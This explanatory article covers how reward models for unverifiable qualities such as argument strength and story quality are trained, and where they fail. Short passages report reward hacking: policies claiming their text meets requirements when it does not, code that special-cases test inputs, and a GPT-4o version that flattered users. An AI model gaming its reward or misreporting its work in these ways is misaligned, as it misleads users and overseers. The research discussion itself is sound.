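# Reward models for qualities that cannot be verified: how they are built and where they fail

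## What is a reward model, and what makes a quality unverifiable?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, usually a single number, as a stand-in for human judgement of the response. Developers use these scores late in the training of a language model, after it has learned to predict text. They have the language model generate responses to many prompts, score the responses with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning. The model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from robotics and game playing for whatever maps a situation to an action. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the text it generates.

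If a program can check the response, the result of the check can serve as the reward in place of a learned model's score. Researchers call this a *verifiable reward*. Nobody has a program that can tell a good short story from a dull one, or a strong argument from a weak one. For qualities like these, developers collect human judgements and train a second model to predict them. Most of the judgements are *preference pairs*, which consist of two responses to one prompt and a label for the one a person preferred. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A cheaper substitute for the trained model is an *LLM judge*, a general large language model prompted to judge texts, for instance to say which of two essays has the stronger argument.

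### Proofs, essays and the ground between them

If the answer to a maths problem is 42, a few lines of code can extract the final answer from a response and compare it with 42. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets the reward in such cases to +1 if the two answers are equivalent and −1 otherwise. For code, a unit test runs the program on known inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. For a formal proof, a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before. All of these checks take little compute and give the same result every time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, adds that the developer knows what computation produces the reward, and so can work out the cause when training goes wrong.

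The prompt "write a story about a lighthouse keeper's last night at work" has no expected output to compare a response with. Two excellent responses might not share a sentence, and two careful readers might rank them in opposite orders. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task verifiable if correctness can be measured objectively against a definitive answer, and non-verifiable if the criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics or creativity. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists properties that make a task verifiable, starting with objective truth ("everyone agrees what good solutions are") and speed of checking. His "verifier's law" holds that a task gets easier to train AI for in proportion to how well its solutions can be checked. This is a rule of thumb, and no one has measured the proportion. The lighthouse story is hard to check mainly because there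 is no agreed right result, and less because checking takes long.

Most writing tasks lie between the maths problem and the story. Jia and colleagues describe a spectrum with maths and code at one end, questions with less structured answers in the middle, and creative writing and extended dialogue at the other end. A question such as "why did German prices explode in 1923?" can come with a reference answer by a historian. A correct response may use entirely different words, so comparing strings fails, but a model can judge whether the response matches the reference. An essay on the same subject is closer to the creative writing end. A program can confirm that the essay keeps to the word limit and that its quotations occur in the works it cites, but not that it makes a good case.

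Developers use different kinds of reward depending on how easily a response can be checked. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model of that name, describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following. For science and maths, its developers use verifiers that are themselves models. These beat a plain answer-matching program by 2.0% on average in their tests, so even verifiable tasks can benefit from more than a simple program. For everything else, they use a generative reward model, a language model trained to generate its verdict as text, to compare each response with a fixed reference response. A response with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or mixed-up languages gets zero reward regardless of the comparison.

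*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tests whether training only on tasks with a checker, without a learned reward, also teaches a model to write well. It keeps the training prompts fixed and changes the reward, then measures the results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, using the version that corrects for length.

| Training prompts | Reward from a verifier | Reward from a reward model |
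|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 29.9 | 34.3 |
| Web questions from many fields | 35.1 | 47.8 |
| Chat requests | – | 61.2 |

More checkable data did not close the gap. A model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions scored 30.3. AlpacaEval 2 uses an LLM judge, so one learned model is grading the effects of training with another, and human readers might see smaller differences. But training with the verifier clearly left most of what the benchmark measures unchanged. With maths prompts, the choice of reward made little difference, presumably because responses to a competition problem can differ little except in the answer.

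Passing a test guarantees only what the test covers, so code that passes may still be impossible to maintain. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, notes that verifiable rewards usually capture a narrow notion of quality. It also describes learning from verifiers and learning from human preferences as different statistical problems. A verifier's signal is fairly clean but can be rare, since nearly every attempt at a hard problem fails and the policy learns nothing from it. Human preferences give a signal for every pair, but the hidden quantity behind these noisy choices is hard to estimate. The review therefore treats verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF rather than a replacement.

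### What makes an argument good

Argument strength is a useful test case among the unverifiable qualities, because scholars have been trying to say what it consists of since antiquity. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, surveyed the existing theories and organised them into a taxonomy of 15 dimensions, which most later computational work has adopted. It has three main branches. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, turn them into questions roughly as follows:

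- **Logical quality (cogency).** Are the premises acceptable, do they bear on the conclusion, and are they enough to support it?
- **Rhetorical quality (effectiveness).** Does the argument persuade its audience? This depends on the speaker's credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, fitting language and good arrangement.
- **Dialectical quality (reasonableness).** Does the argument help resolve the disagreement? It should be one the audience can accept as a contribution, it should move the discussion forward, and it should rebut the counter-arguments.

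Suppose a town is debating whether to close its high street to cars, and a popular shopkeeper argues that trade will rise because it rose in the next town after a closure. The cogency of her argument depends on whether trade really rose there, whether the two towns are alike, and whether one town is enough evidence. Its effectiveness depends on whether it persuades the people at the meeting. Its reasonableness depends on whether she has dealt with the objection about deliveries and disabled drivers. She might win the vote with her one example even if a traffic engineer with forty pages of regression tables had the better case.

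An argument can have some of these merits without the others, as the philosopher J. Anthony Blair argues in *The Relationships Among Logic, Dialectic And Rhetoric* (2002). In his example from Shakespeare, Mark Antony's speech over Caesar's body persuades the crowd without answering the objections. Antony keeps their minds on Caesar's generosity, and for the moment they forget his imperial ambitions. A thorough argument, on the other hand, can get so complicated that listeners lose the thread or begin to suspect that the speaker is dressing up a weak case. Blair concludes that persuasiveness has no necessary connection with the other two merits, and that how often they coincide in practice is a question for experiment. By contrast, he thinks logic and dialectic are partly interdependent, because a conclusion lacks sufficient support while serious objections to it stand unanswered, and a reply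 built on bad reasoning does not answer an objection.

Blair also argues that when the standards conflict, which one should win depends on the purpose. A defence lawyer's closing speech ought to persuade, within the rules of the court, even if its logic has holes. A philosophy paper ought to be rigorous, and readers forgive it for being clumsy. Somebody deciding what to believe should go by logic and dialectic. The labels used to train reward models don't capture this, because a label on a preference pair records only which option a person chose. Unless the instructions to the rater fix a purpose, the label could stand for any of the three merits, or the rater's own mixture of them. In *CLEAR*, a study of how language models rewrite arguments, Huber and Niklaus (2025) explicitly decline to define one universal measure of argument quality for a similar reason. The same argument might be good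 from a five-year-old and bad from a professor at a conference, and an argument with false premises can convince people, as fake news does.

Defining a quality does not ensure that people agree on how to score it. Three expert researchers used written criteria to score the arguments in the 2017 collection from 1 to 3 on all 15 dimensions. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) reports their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality, well below the agreement expected when answers can be checked.

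Carelessness or loose wording surely explains some of that disagreement, but probably not all of it. In *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models*, Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues (2024) discuss a claim from an online debate about censoring the racial slur in *Huckleberry Finn*, that Twain had captured everyday Midwestern English. The claim is plainly relevant, but whether it persuades a reader may depend on whether the reader is African American, or on how clear a logical connection the reader expects. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) predicts that people with different lives and values will give conflicting ratings. If that is right, more careful raters would reduce the disagreement without removing it.

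### From choices to a score

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a method for turning paired comparisons into scores that rank the items. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. People watched two clips of a second or two each and picked the better one, a neural network learned a reward from their picks, and a policy trained on that reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which a reward is hard to write by hand. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and they were just as useful for learning.

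*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using about 64,000 human comparisons. Labellers preferred summaries from the paper's smaller policy, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the references, the figure was 43%.

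The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a positive strength and sets its chance of winning a comparison equal to its share of the combined strength:

P(A preferred to B) = strength(A) / (strength(A) + strength(B))

An item of strength 3 thus beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. A neural network can output any number, including negative ones, so one writes the strength as exp(r), where r is the network's score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) then gives

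P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting the chance of a win from the gap between two players' ratings.

To build the network, Stiennon and colleagues took a language model that could already write summaries and added a final layer with a single number as its output. The result is a *scalar reward model*, which gives one number per response and no reasons. Training looks for the scores under which the recorded human choices come out as probable as possible. The probability of all the choices together is a product over the pairs. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the largest value into the smallest, which leaves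 a loss for each pair of

loss = −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Say response A has a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a reader prefers A is sigmoid(0.8), or about 0.69. If the reader chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the reader chose B, which had a predicted probability of only 0.31, the loss is about 1.17. Each training step raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's, and the change is larger when the predicted probability of that choice was lower.

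If 69 of 100 readers choose A from this pair, the average loss is lowest at a gap of ln(69/31), or 0.80. The gap therefore reflects how consistently people choose A over B, not how much better A is. If two essays differ only by a spelling mistake and all 100 readers choose the clean one, the loss keeps falling however large the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues counter this by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, so the predicted probability of a choice never exceeds 95%.

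The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both leaves the probability at 0.69 and the loss at 0.37, so the data fit both versions equally well. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt would not change the probabilities or the loss either. A score therefore has no meaning by itself, and a sonnet that scores 7 is not necessarily better of its kind than a cover letter that scores 5. Developers choose the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. On that scale, a summary that scores 0.8 should beat an average reference about 69% of the time, if the model is right.

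A single score also doesn't show why raters disagreed. If half the raters judge by cogency and half by effectiveness, a rigorous but dull argument and a rousing but thin one will split the votes evenly and get equal scores, just like two mediocre arguments that nobody can tell apart. One solution is to collect a separate choice for each dimension. Ocampo and colleagues used a dataset of 1,271 arguments on 20 topics, for which crowd workers had made these separate choices in nearly 14,000 comparisons. They gave the same pairs to 12 LLM judges and fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking for each dimension. Another solution is to give the judge a rubric, which is a written list of criteria.

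### Using the score

In training, developers rarely let the policy chase the score alone. Stiennon and colleagues subtract a cost for drifting away from the model they started with:

reward = r(x, y) − β ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the original model (the reference model), and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a response ten times as likely, the penalty is β times ln 10, or about 2.3β. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the penalty is called the *KL penalty*. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one type of response and keeps responses close to the kind of text that the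 reward model was trained on. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the exact solution for an idealised policy, which multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales. Suppose A and B were equally likely at the start and A scores 0.8 higher. With β = 1, the trained policy favours A by 69 to 31, the same odds as the readers. With β = 0.2, it favours A by about 98 to 2, so a weak penalty can turn a mild majority preference into near-uniform behaviour.

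*Best-of-N* draws N responses to the same prompt from the unmodified policy, scores each of them, and keeps the one with the highest score. Raising N has a similar effect to lowering β in training, because it selects from further into the top tail of the scores. With N = 16, the winner is on average at about the 94th percentile of what the policy would produce for that prompt, and with N = 100 at about the 99th. Each answer takes N times the computation, but the policy needs no further training, and every answer is one it could have produced anyway. The arbitrary zero of the scale doesn't affect the choice, because all the candidates answer the same prompt.

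Both methods favour responses that score high, whatever the cause of the high score. *Reward hacking* means raising the score without improving the quality it was meant to measure. Jia and colleagues describe a case in creative writing that they call over-explanation: after RLHF, models often append a long account of how perfectly the text meets the user's requirements, even when it does not. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports more generally that models optimised for open-ended writing without a verifier tend towards fluent but poor text, known as "AI slop". Stiennon and colleagues' reward model is open to this because, as they say, it has limited capacity and was trained on only a small number of comparisons from a fairly narrow range of summaries, while the policy is free to move outside that range.

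A policy can also hack a verifier, for example by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Shapira and colleagues distinguish faults in a verifier from bias in a learned reward. If a verifier rewards the wrong thing, somebody specified it wrongly and can in principle correct the specification. Bias in a learned reward may instead come from the people whose choices trained it. If raters tend to choose the answer that agrees with them, a reward model will reward agreement even if it has no bugs and predicts the raters perfectly.

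## Where do the human judgements come from, and how far do readers agree?

Developers get the labels for reward models mainly from paid raters, trained experts, votes on websites, thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat products, and edits by professional writers. Labels from each source reflect something besides quality, and this also affects the reward model's scores.

### Paid raters, experts and users

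Paid raters supply labels cheaply and in bulk. The PRISM dataset, from late 2023, contains ratings by about 1,500 crowdworkers. They first completed a survey on how much attributes such as factuality, fluency and creativity mattered to them, then put questions to up to four language models at once and rated each response from 1 to 100. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed 29,347 of these ratings, comparing only responses to the same prompt. Length, formatting and refusal wording were not in the survey, but they were associated with the ratings at least as strongly as text measures of the surveyed attributes were.

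This doesn't show that the raters ignored factuality. The comparison favours length because a program can count words much more accurately than it can detect factuality from wording. Raters who said they cared about an attribute did favour models that other participants saw as strong on it. But a reward model is also limited to the text, and length and formatting are the easiest features to detect there.

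Experts cost more than crowdworkers. In one study discussed below, professional writers received $100 for ranking ten sets of three texts, while crowdworkers in another earned $12 an hour. Experts notice faults that other readers miss, but their labels also reflect the conventions they learned in their training programmes.

Thumbs-up ratings are free for the developer and come from the people who wanted the answers. But each one rates a single response without comparing it to another, and many users never give one. The ratings also record whether the user was pleased, which is how they contributed to a 2025 version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

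### Reddit votes: LitBench

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, people post a premise, others write stories for it, and readers upvote the ones they like. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*, turned these votes into preference pairs. Two stories for the same premise form a pair, and the one with more upvotes counts as preferred. Raw vote counts would make poor labels, since a story posted early has longer to collect votes, so the researchers applied several filters:

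- Each story has at least 10 upvotes, at least 50 words and at most 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words).
- The winner leads by at least 25% of its own count. A story with 14 upvotes can therefore beat one with 10.
- The winner appeared later than the loser, so it can't owe its lead to a longer time on the page.
- Among the remaining pairs, the winner was the longer story in 65.25% of cases. The researchers removed pairs until winners were shorter as often as longer, with matching differences in length.

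This left 43,827 training pairs, from stories posted before 2023, and 2,480 test pairs from later stories. (The released copy, Hugging Face's *LitBench-Test*, lists 2,381.)

To test the filters, Fein and colleagues trained small reward models on less carefully filtered data. Without the rule about posting times, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, even with 395,000 training pairs. With that rule but no pruning for length, accuracy reached 70% with 1.03 million pairs, and the model strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. The same model was more accurate when trained on the fully filtered set, which is less than a twentieth of the size of the 1.03-million-pair set. Part of that advantage comes from the test set, which went through the same filters, so a model that relies on length was bound to do badly on it.

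The best models trained on the filtered pairs, a scalar reward model and a generative one that outputs only its verdict, each agreed with the votes 78% of the time. The best of ten general LLM judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, reached 73%. When the researchers trained the generative model to write reasons before its verdict, using GPT-4.1's reasons as examples, its agreement with the votes fell to 72%.

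The meaning of the 78% depends on what Reddit's voters reward. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that winners often had a twist or a clever joke, while losers felt dry or were hard to follow. Grammatical errors did not generally distinguish losers from winners. A simple model built on 32 automatically extracted features predicted 61.2% of the votes. Inner thoughts, witty dialogue and self-reference counted in a story's favour, and long passages of world-building counted against it. These are recognisable literary features, but the preferences among them are one forum's taste. An earlier version of *LitBench* (2025) notes that Reddit's users skew male, educated and middle-aged, and that people upvote partly for social reasons.

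The researchers also tested whether the reward model predicts human preferences between machine-written stories. They generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and used the reward model to select the best and worst for each prompt. Then 46 crowdworkers compared these pairs, with 10 to 13 people judging each one. They preferred the story the model ranked higher 56.4% of the time. This is better than chance, and the earlier version reports that the best LLM judge did no better than chance on the same task. But the margin is small, since the best and worst of 64 stories should be about as far apart as the model can place them. Perhaps 64 stories from two related models differ less than stories by different Reddit users. The crowdworkers may also have disagreed with one another, which is discussed below.

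### Edits by professional writers

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) inferred preferences from edits rather than asking people to choose between versions. Professional writers had improved 1,282 machine-written paragraphs by cutting clichés, purple prose and unnecessary exposition, with about eight edits per paragraph. The edited version counts as preferred to the draft, and each version also has a quality score from 1 to 10. The two versions share their content, so the pair isolates the wording, whereas the responses in an ordinary preference pair can differ in many ways at once and may both be bad. For the same reason, the edits provide little information about plot or structure, which a writer can't repair by changing phrases in a paragraph of 150 to 400 words.

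The researchers trained reward models on 1,000 of these pairs and tested them on five collections. Fein and colleagues later ran their best LitBench model on the same collections, so edits and upvotes can be compared directly as training data.

| Test collection | What a pair contains | Accuracy, trained on edits | Accuracy, trained on upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Published fiction and a machine imitation | 99.8% | 50.2% |
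| Art or Artifice | Stories ranked by experts, mostly machine-written | 80.6% | 47.2% |
| LAMP-test | Machine drafts and edited versions of them | 72.6% | 47.8% |
| Style Mimic | An award-winning author and a student's imitation | 67.3% | 66.8% |
| LM Arena | Two machine responses, judged by visitors to a public website | 51.0% | 53.8% |

The edit-trained model almost never fails when one text is human and the other is machine-written. Neither does Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, which scored 100% on Synthetic Mirror without any training in quality. So the edit-trained model seems to have learned largely what machine-written text sounds like. The upvote-trained model could not have learned this, because people wrote all the stories in LitBench. The edit-trained and upvote-trained models do equally well on Style Mimic, the only collection with no machine-written text.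 In Style Mimic and Synthetic Mirror, nobody compared the texts, and the famous author's text was assumed to be better.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 74.3%, which is the unweighted average of the five results. Counting every pair equally lowers this to about 70%, because the largest collection is LM Arena, where the model's accuracy is close to chance.

They also ran a more demanding test with nine professional writers. For each of 100 machine drafts they generated 20 edited versions, and the writers ranked the draft, a random edit and the edit that the reward model scored highest. The highest-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, against 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. Across all comparisons the writers agreed with the reward model 66% of the time, and 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point. An individual writer agreed with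 the model only 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, but 80% when it was above three points. The size of the gap is therefore a usable sign of how far to trust the model's preference, at least for edits of this kind.

### How far do readers agree?

Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement between people who choose or classify. Like Krippendorff's alpha, it is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) measured agreement among 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 general readers with a college education. Both groups compared pairs of short excerpts in the style of 50 famous authors, one by a trained writer and one by a language model, without knowing which was which.

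On writing quality, kappa was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers. If both excerpts in a pair are equally likely to win, two trained readers would agree on about 70% of pairs and two general readers on 54%, compared with 50% by chance.

The groups also had opposite preferences. Trained readers strongly favoured the human writer, with an odds ratio of 0.13, where 1 means no preference and lower values favour the human. General readers favoured the machine, with a ratio of 1.82. Although general readers often disagreed with one another, their thousands of choices were not random, and a reward model trained on them would learn the overall preference for the machine. A developer who picked these cheaper raters would therefore get a reward model that tends to score machine writing higher, contrary to what trained readers want.

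The two groups disagreed less when the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works. Both then preferred the model's excerpt, at predicted rates of 58% for trained readers and 70% for general readers. Kappa rose to 0.67 among trained readers but only to 0.12 among general readers. The same kind of reader can therefore agree much more or less depending on the texts.

Other recent figures for stories and essays vary just as widely. In *RAVEL* (2026), 36 people with a background in writing scored machine-written texts and reached a kappa of 0.71. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, cites an alpha of 0.72 for a scale of psychological depth in stories. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) had three annotators judge retold stories and reports reliabilities from 0.36 for whether the events are logical to 0.67 for whether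 they connect rationally. These two figures are for the average of the three annotators' ratings, which is more reliable than one annotator's ratings. The same data imply about 0.16 and 0.40 for a single annotator.

Part of the disagreement is systematic. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) modelled each reader's preferences separately across five datasets and found two groups of readers, based on the features that predicted their choices. One group, mostly non-experts, judged texts by readability and richness of language. The other, mostly experts, judged them by how the themes develop, how varied the rhetoric is and how the emotional tone changes.

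### What an average hides

Suppose 60% of readers prefer story A to story B nine times in ten, and the other 40% prefer B nine times in ten. A then wins

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

of all comparisons. The Bradley-Terry score gap that fits this is ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. Separate reward models for the two groups would have gaps of ln 9, or about 2.2, in opposite directions. The shared score makes A look marginally better, when in fact nearly every reader has a strong preference.

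A weak KL penalty then magnifies the majority's lead, as in the last section's example. At β = 0.2, the policy produces A about 83% of the time. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) says that using a single reward function for all users "collapses heterogeneous preferences into a generic reward". Researchers have also suggested that this shared reward function is one reason language models write such similar prose.

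### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Disagreement also limits how accurate a reward model can appear. If the majority view of readers is treated as the truth and a single reader's label matches it 80% of the time, a perfect model would agree with only 80% of the labels. A model that is right about the majority for 90% of pairs would agree with 74%, assuming its errors are independent of the reader's, because both would be right on 72% of pairs (0.9 × 0.8) and both wrong on 2% (0.1 × 0.2).

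Kappa can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on how often a model can match readers' choices. If both options are equally likely to win, a model that sees only the texts can match a randomly chosen reader at most (1 + √κ)/2 of the time. This limit is 82% for the trained readers, whose kappa was 0.41, and 64% for the general readers, whose kappa was 0.08. If the crowdworkers in the LitBench study resembled those general readers, the study's 56.4% should be compared with 64% rather than 100%, which makes the result look better, though still not strong.

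The calculation assumes that the model's errors are independent of the label's errors, but often they aren't. If Reddit's voters favour jokes more than other readers do, a model can learn to favour jokes too, which raises its measured accuracy without making it better at predicting what other readers like. So 78% on LitBench may understate the model's true accuracy because the votes are noisy, or overstate it because the model shares the voters' particular tastes. More votes per story would reduce the noise but wouldn't correct for those tastes. Some benchmarks also have people check the pairs, as *Beyond Correctness* (2025) did for the 1,800 pairs in WritingPreferenceBench.

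Low scores do not always come from disagreement among readers. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested how well one language model can convey about 1,200 criteria to another through labelled examples. Even larger models seem likely to fail on some criteria, such as comic voice, although people agreed moderately or well on 76% of those.

### Modelling readers separately

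A distributional reward model addresses the averaging problem by predicting the spread of readers' scores instead of a single number. For the two stories above, it would ideally show two groups of readers, each preferring a different story by 2.2 points. Training it requires data that record who gave each label, because a 58-to-42 vote can come from either divided or indifferent readers. The developer must still decide whether the policy should follow the majority, avoid what a large minority dislikes, or write differently for different people.

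A personal reward model learns one reader's choices. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) had 60 people each choose between 100 pairs of short literary passages, and found minimal agreement among them. A small model fine-tuned on 90 of one person's choices predicted that person's other choices with 75.8% accuracy, and 15 choices were enough for about 70%. A model trained to predict the majority view reached 67.7%, no better than an LLM judge given none of the data. The 75.8% and 67.7% were measured against different labels, so the difference between them is not the gain from personalisation. The majority labels were also noisy, since 6,000 choices over 2,000 pairs is only three per pair. But the results show that individual taste in fiction is consistent enough to learn from a modest number of choices.

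It would be easier to ask people what they like, and a full answer could help a lot. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), general reward models pick the response that suits a particular user 70–75% of the time, while a judge that has the user's actual criteria does so 97.8–99.1% of the time. But real users rarely supply such criteria, and what they do say about themselves is a weak guide to their preferences. Chung and colleagues found that a survey of reading habits and tastes added little information beyond readers' choices. Chen and colleagues also found that people's stated general priorities were a weak guide to their ratings, except that people who had asked for shorter answers in written feedback, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight when they rated.

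Example texts may work better than surveys. *PersRM-R1* (2025) describes a reward model that compares a response with samples of a person's writing. It reports accuracies of 93.8% and 94.6% on two test sets, where a general reward model of similar size scored 67.8% and 69.2%. But both sets derive from collections for identifying authors, so they test how well a model recognises a person's style more than how well it predicts what that person will enjoy reading.

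Personalisation has brought only small gains in ordinary conversation with chatbots. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years after they had given their ratings. Each talked, without knowing which was which, to a generic model, a model prompted with their profile, a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings, and a model that had also learned from their own. People preferred both trained models to the other two, but the personalised model beat the pooled one only marginally. Chen and colleagues got a similar result when they predicted choices in the original PRISM data. The best use of personal information added 0.13 percentage points of accuracy, while a stronger model of the pooled ratings added 1.11. They found stable differences between people, especially in how much weight people gave to length, but a median of six conversations per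 person was too few to estimate those differences well.

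## How do written reasons and rubrics change the score?

A scalar reward model's score doesn't show whether a story lost marks for its plot or its spelling. Developers can instead train a generative reward model to write reasons before its verdict, or compute the score from separate rubric criteria. Some recent systems do both and also have a model write the rubric.

### Training a judge to give reasons

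Jia and colleagues at Alibaba built a generative reward model for *Writing-Zero* that compares two responses to a writing prompt. Its instructions contain some general principles of good writing. The model adds principles for the case at hand, which might be warmth and brevity for a wedding toast. It then generates a critique that applies the principles and scores each response from 0 to 10.

The researchers started with 30,000 preference pairs for writing prompts. They scored them with a scalar reward model they had trained on 200,000 pairs, and kept about 10,000 in which the chosen response scored high and led by a wide margin. This probably removed many mislabelled pairs, but it may also have passed the scalar model's biases on to the new judge. If the scalar model favours long responses, pairs in which the longer response won will tend to have wider margins and so are more likely to be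 kept. Length would then predict the winner better in the filtered data than in the original labels.

The labels record which response won but not why, so the researchers also needed critiques for the judge to imitate. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, assess 1,000 of the pairs with the responses in both orders. It scored the first response higher about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a judge without position bias. The researchers kept 500 pairs for which its verdict matched the label in both orders, giving them 1,000 fine-tuning examples, two per pair. Random guessing would pass this filter on a quarter of the pairs, so some of the critiques may have reached the right verdict by luck.

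In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the judge generated several assessments of each pair. Each assessment earned +1 if it scored the chosen response higher, −1 if lower, and 0 for a tie. (It earned a separate +1 if both scores were between 0 and 10, and −1 otherwise.) A program can compute this reward, so training the judge is a verifiable task, with the human label as the right answer.

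Jia and colleagues made two adjustments to this reward. The first concerns the score margin. If the chosen response leads by less than 2 points, the reward shrinks in proportion, so scores of 7.5 and 7 earn 0.25 instead of 1. A wrong verdict costs a full point however narrow it is. Suppose 58% of raters prefer story A to story B. A judge that puts A ahead by 2 points earns on average

0.58 × 1 − 0.42 × 1 = 0.16

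while a judge that puts A ahead by half a point earns

0.58 × 0.25 − 0.42 × 1 = −0.275

The judge therefore does best with a wide gap between its scores, even if readers are nearly split. Unlike in a Bradley-Terry model, the size of this gap doesn't reflect how consistently people agree.

The other adjustment corrects position bias. After fine-tuning, the judge favoured the second response, whereas Claude favoured the first. Training on both orders brought the share of verdicts for the first response back to about half on average, but it still varied widely from batch to batch. The researchers reduced this variation by weighting correct verdicts. If the judge favours the first response in 60% of a batch, correct verdicts for the first response get a weight of 0.8 and those for the second get 1.2.

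The judge was still improving when training had to stop. It learns from differences between its attempts at the same pair, so it learns nothing from a pair if every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong. Late in training, this was true of more than 95% of pairs, and finding useful ones took too much computation.

The reward also doesn't depend on whether the critique makes sense. A judge could write nonsense about a poem's imagery and still earn +1 by scoring the right poem higher. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes a way to score the critique too. One model, which isn't given the preference label, lists up to five points that a good comparison should address. A second model then checks how the critique, with its verdict removed, deals with each point.

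### Training a policy against the judge

A judge that compares pairs needs a reference for each new response. In *Writing-Zero*, the policy generates a group of responses to a prompt, say 16, and one drawn at random serves as the temporary reference. Each response earns +1 if the judge scores it above the reference and −1 otherwise, and training makes responses that earn +1 more likely and those that earn −1 less likely. Jia and colleagues had considered using a good response from an earlier round as the reference, but the policy soon produced better responses than that one.

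A single comparison gives a noisy reward. If the judge's verdicts are consistent, the fourth-best of 16 responses beats 12 of the others and loses to 3. Its reward would average 0.6 over many draws of the reference, but any one draw gives it +1 or −1. An unusually good or bad reference gives nearly all the responses the same reward, so the researchers skip a prompt if 13 or more of the 16 verdicts agree. The reward is also purely relative, so about half the stories in a group of 16 dull ones would still earn +1.

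Jia and colleagues trained the same base model, which had only learned to predict text, once with this method and once with their scalar reward model.

| | Scalar reward model | Generative reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the reward model on creative writing | 64.7% | 57.5% |
| Accuracy of the reward model on everyday copywriting | 62.8% | 54.8% |
| Trained policy's score on an in-house writing test | 2.83 | 3.84 |
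| Trained policy's score on WritingBench, a public benchmark | 8.87 | 8.29 |
| Length of self-justification relative to the whole response | 22% | 4% |

On the in-house test, the less accurate reward model produced the better policy. WritingBench favors the policy trained with the scalar model, but that ranking is hard to trust because that policy had begun to produce gibberish. The in-house test also has a weakness, since its scores come from another learned scalar model. The two policies differ in their training algorithm as well as their reward model, so we can't tell from the table how much the written reasons contributed.

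The researchers also had people compare responses to 166 prompts, this time from policies trained from a model already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The policy trained with the generative judge gave a better response than the starting model on 47 prompts and a worse one on 13. Its response was better than that of the policy trained on the scalar reward on 28 prompts, worse on 18 and equal on 120. Chance could easily produce a split of 28 to 18, so these human comparisons are weak evidence that training with the generative judge produces a better policy than training on the scalar reward.

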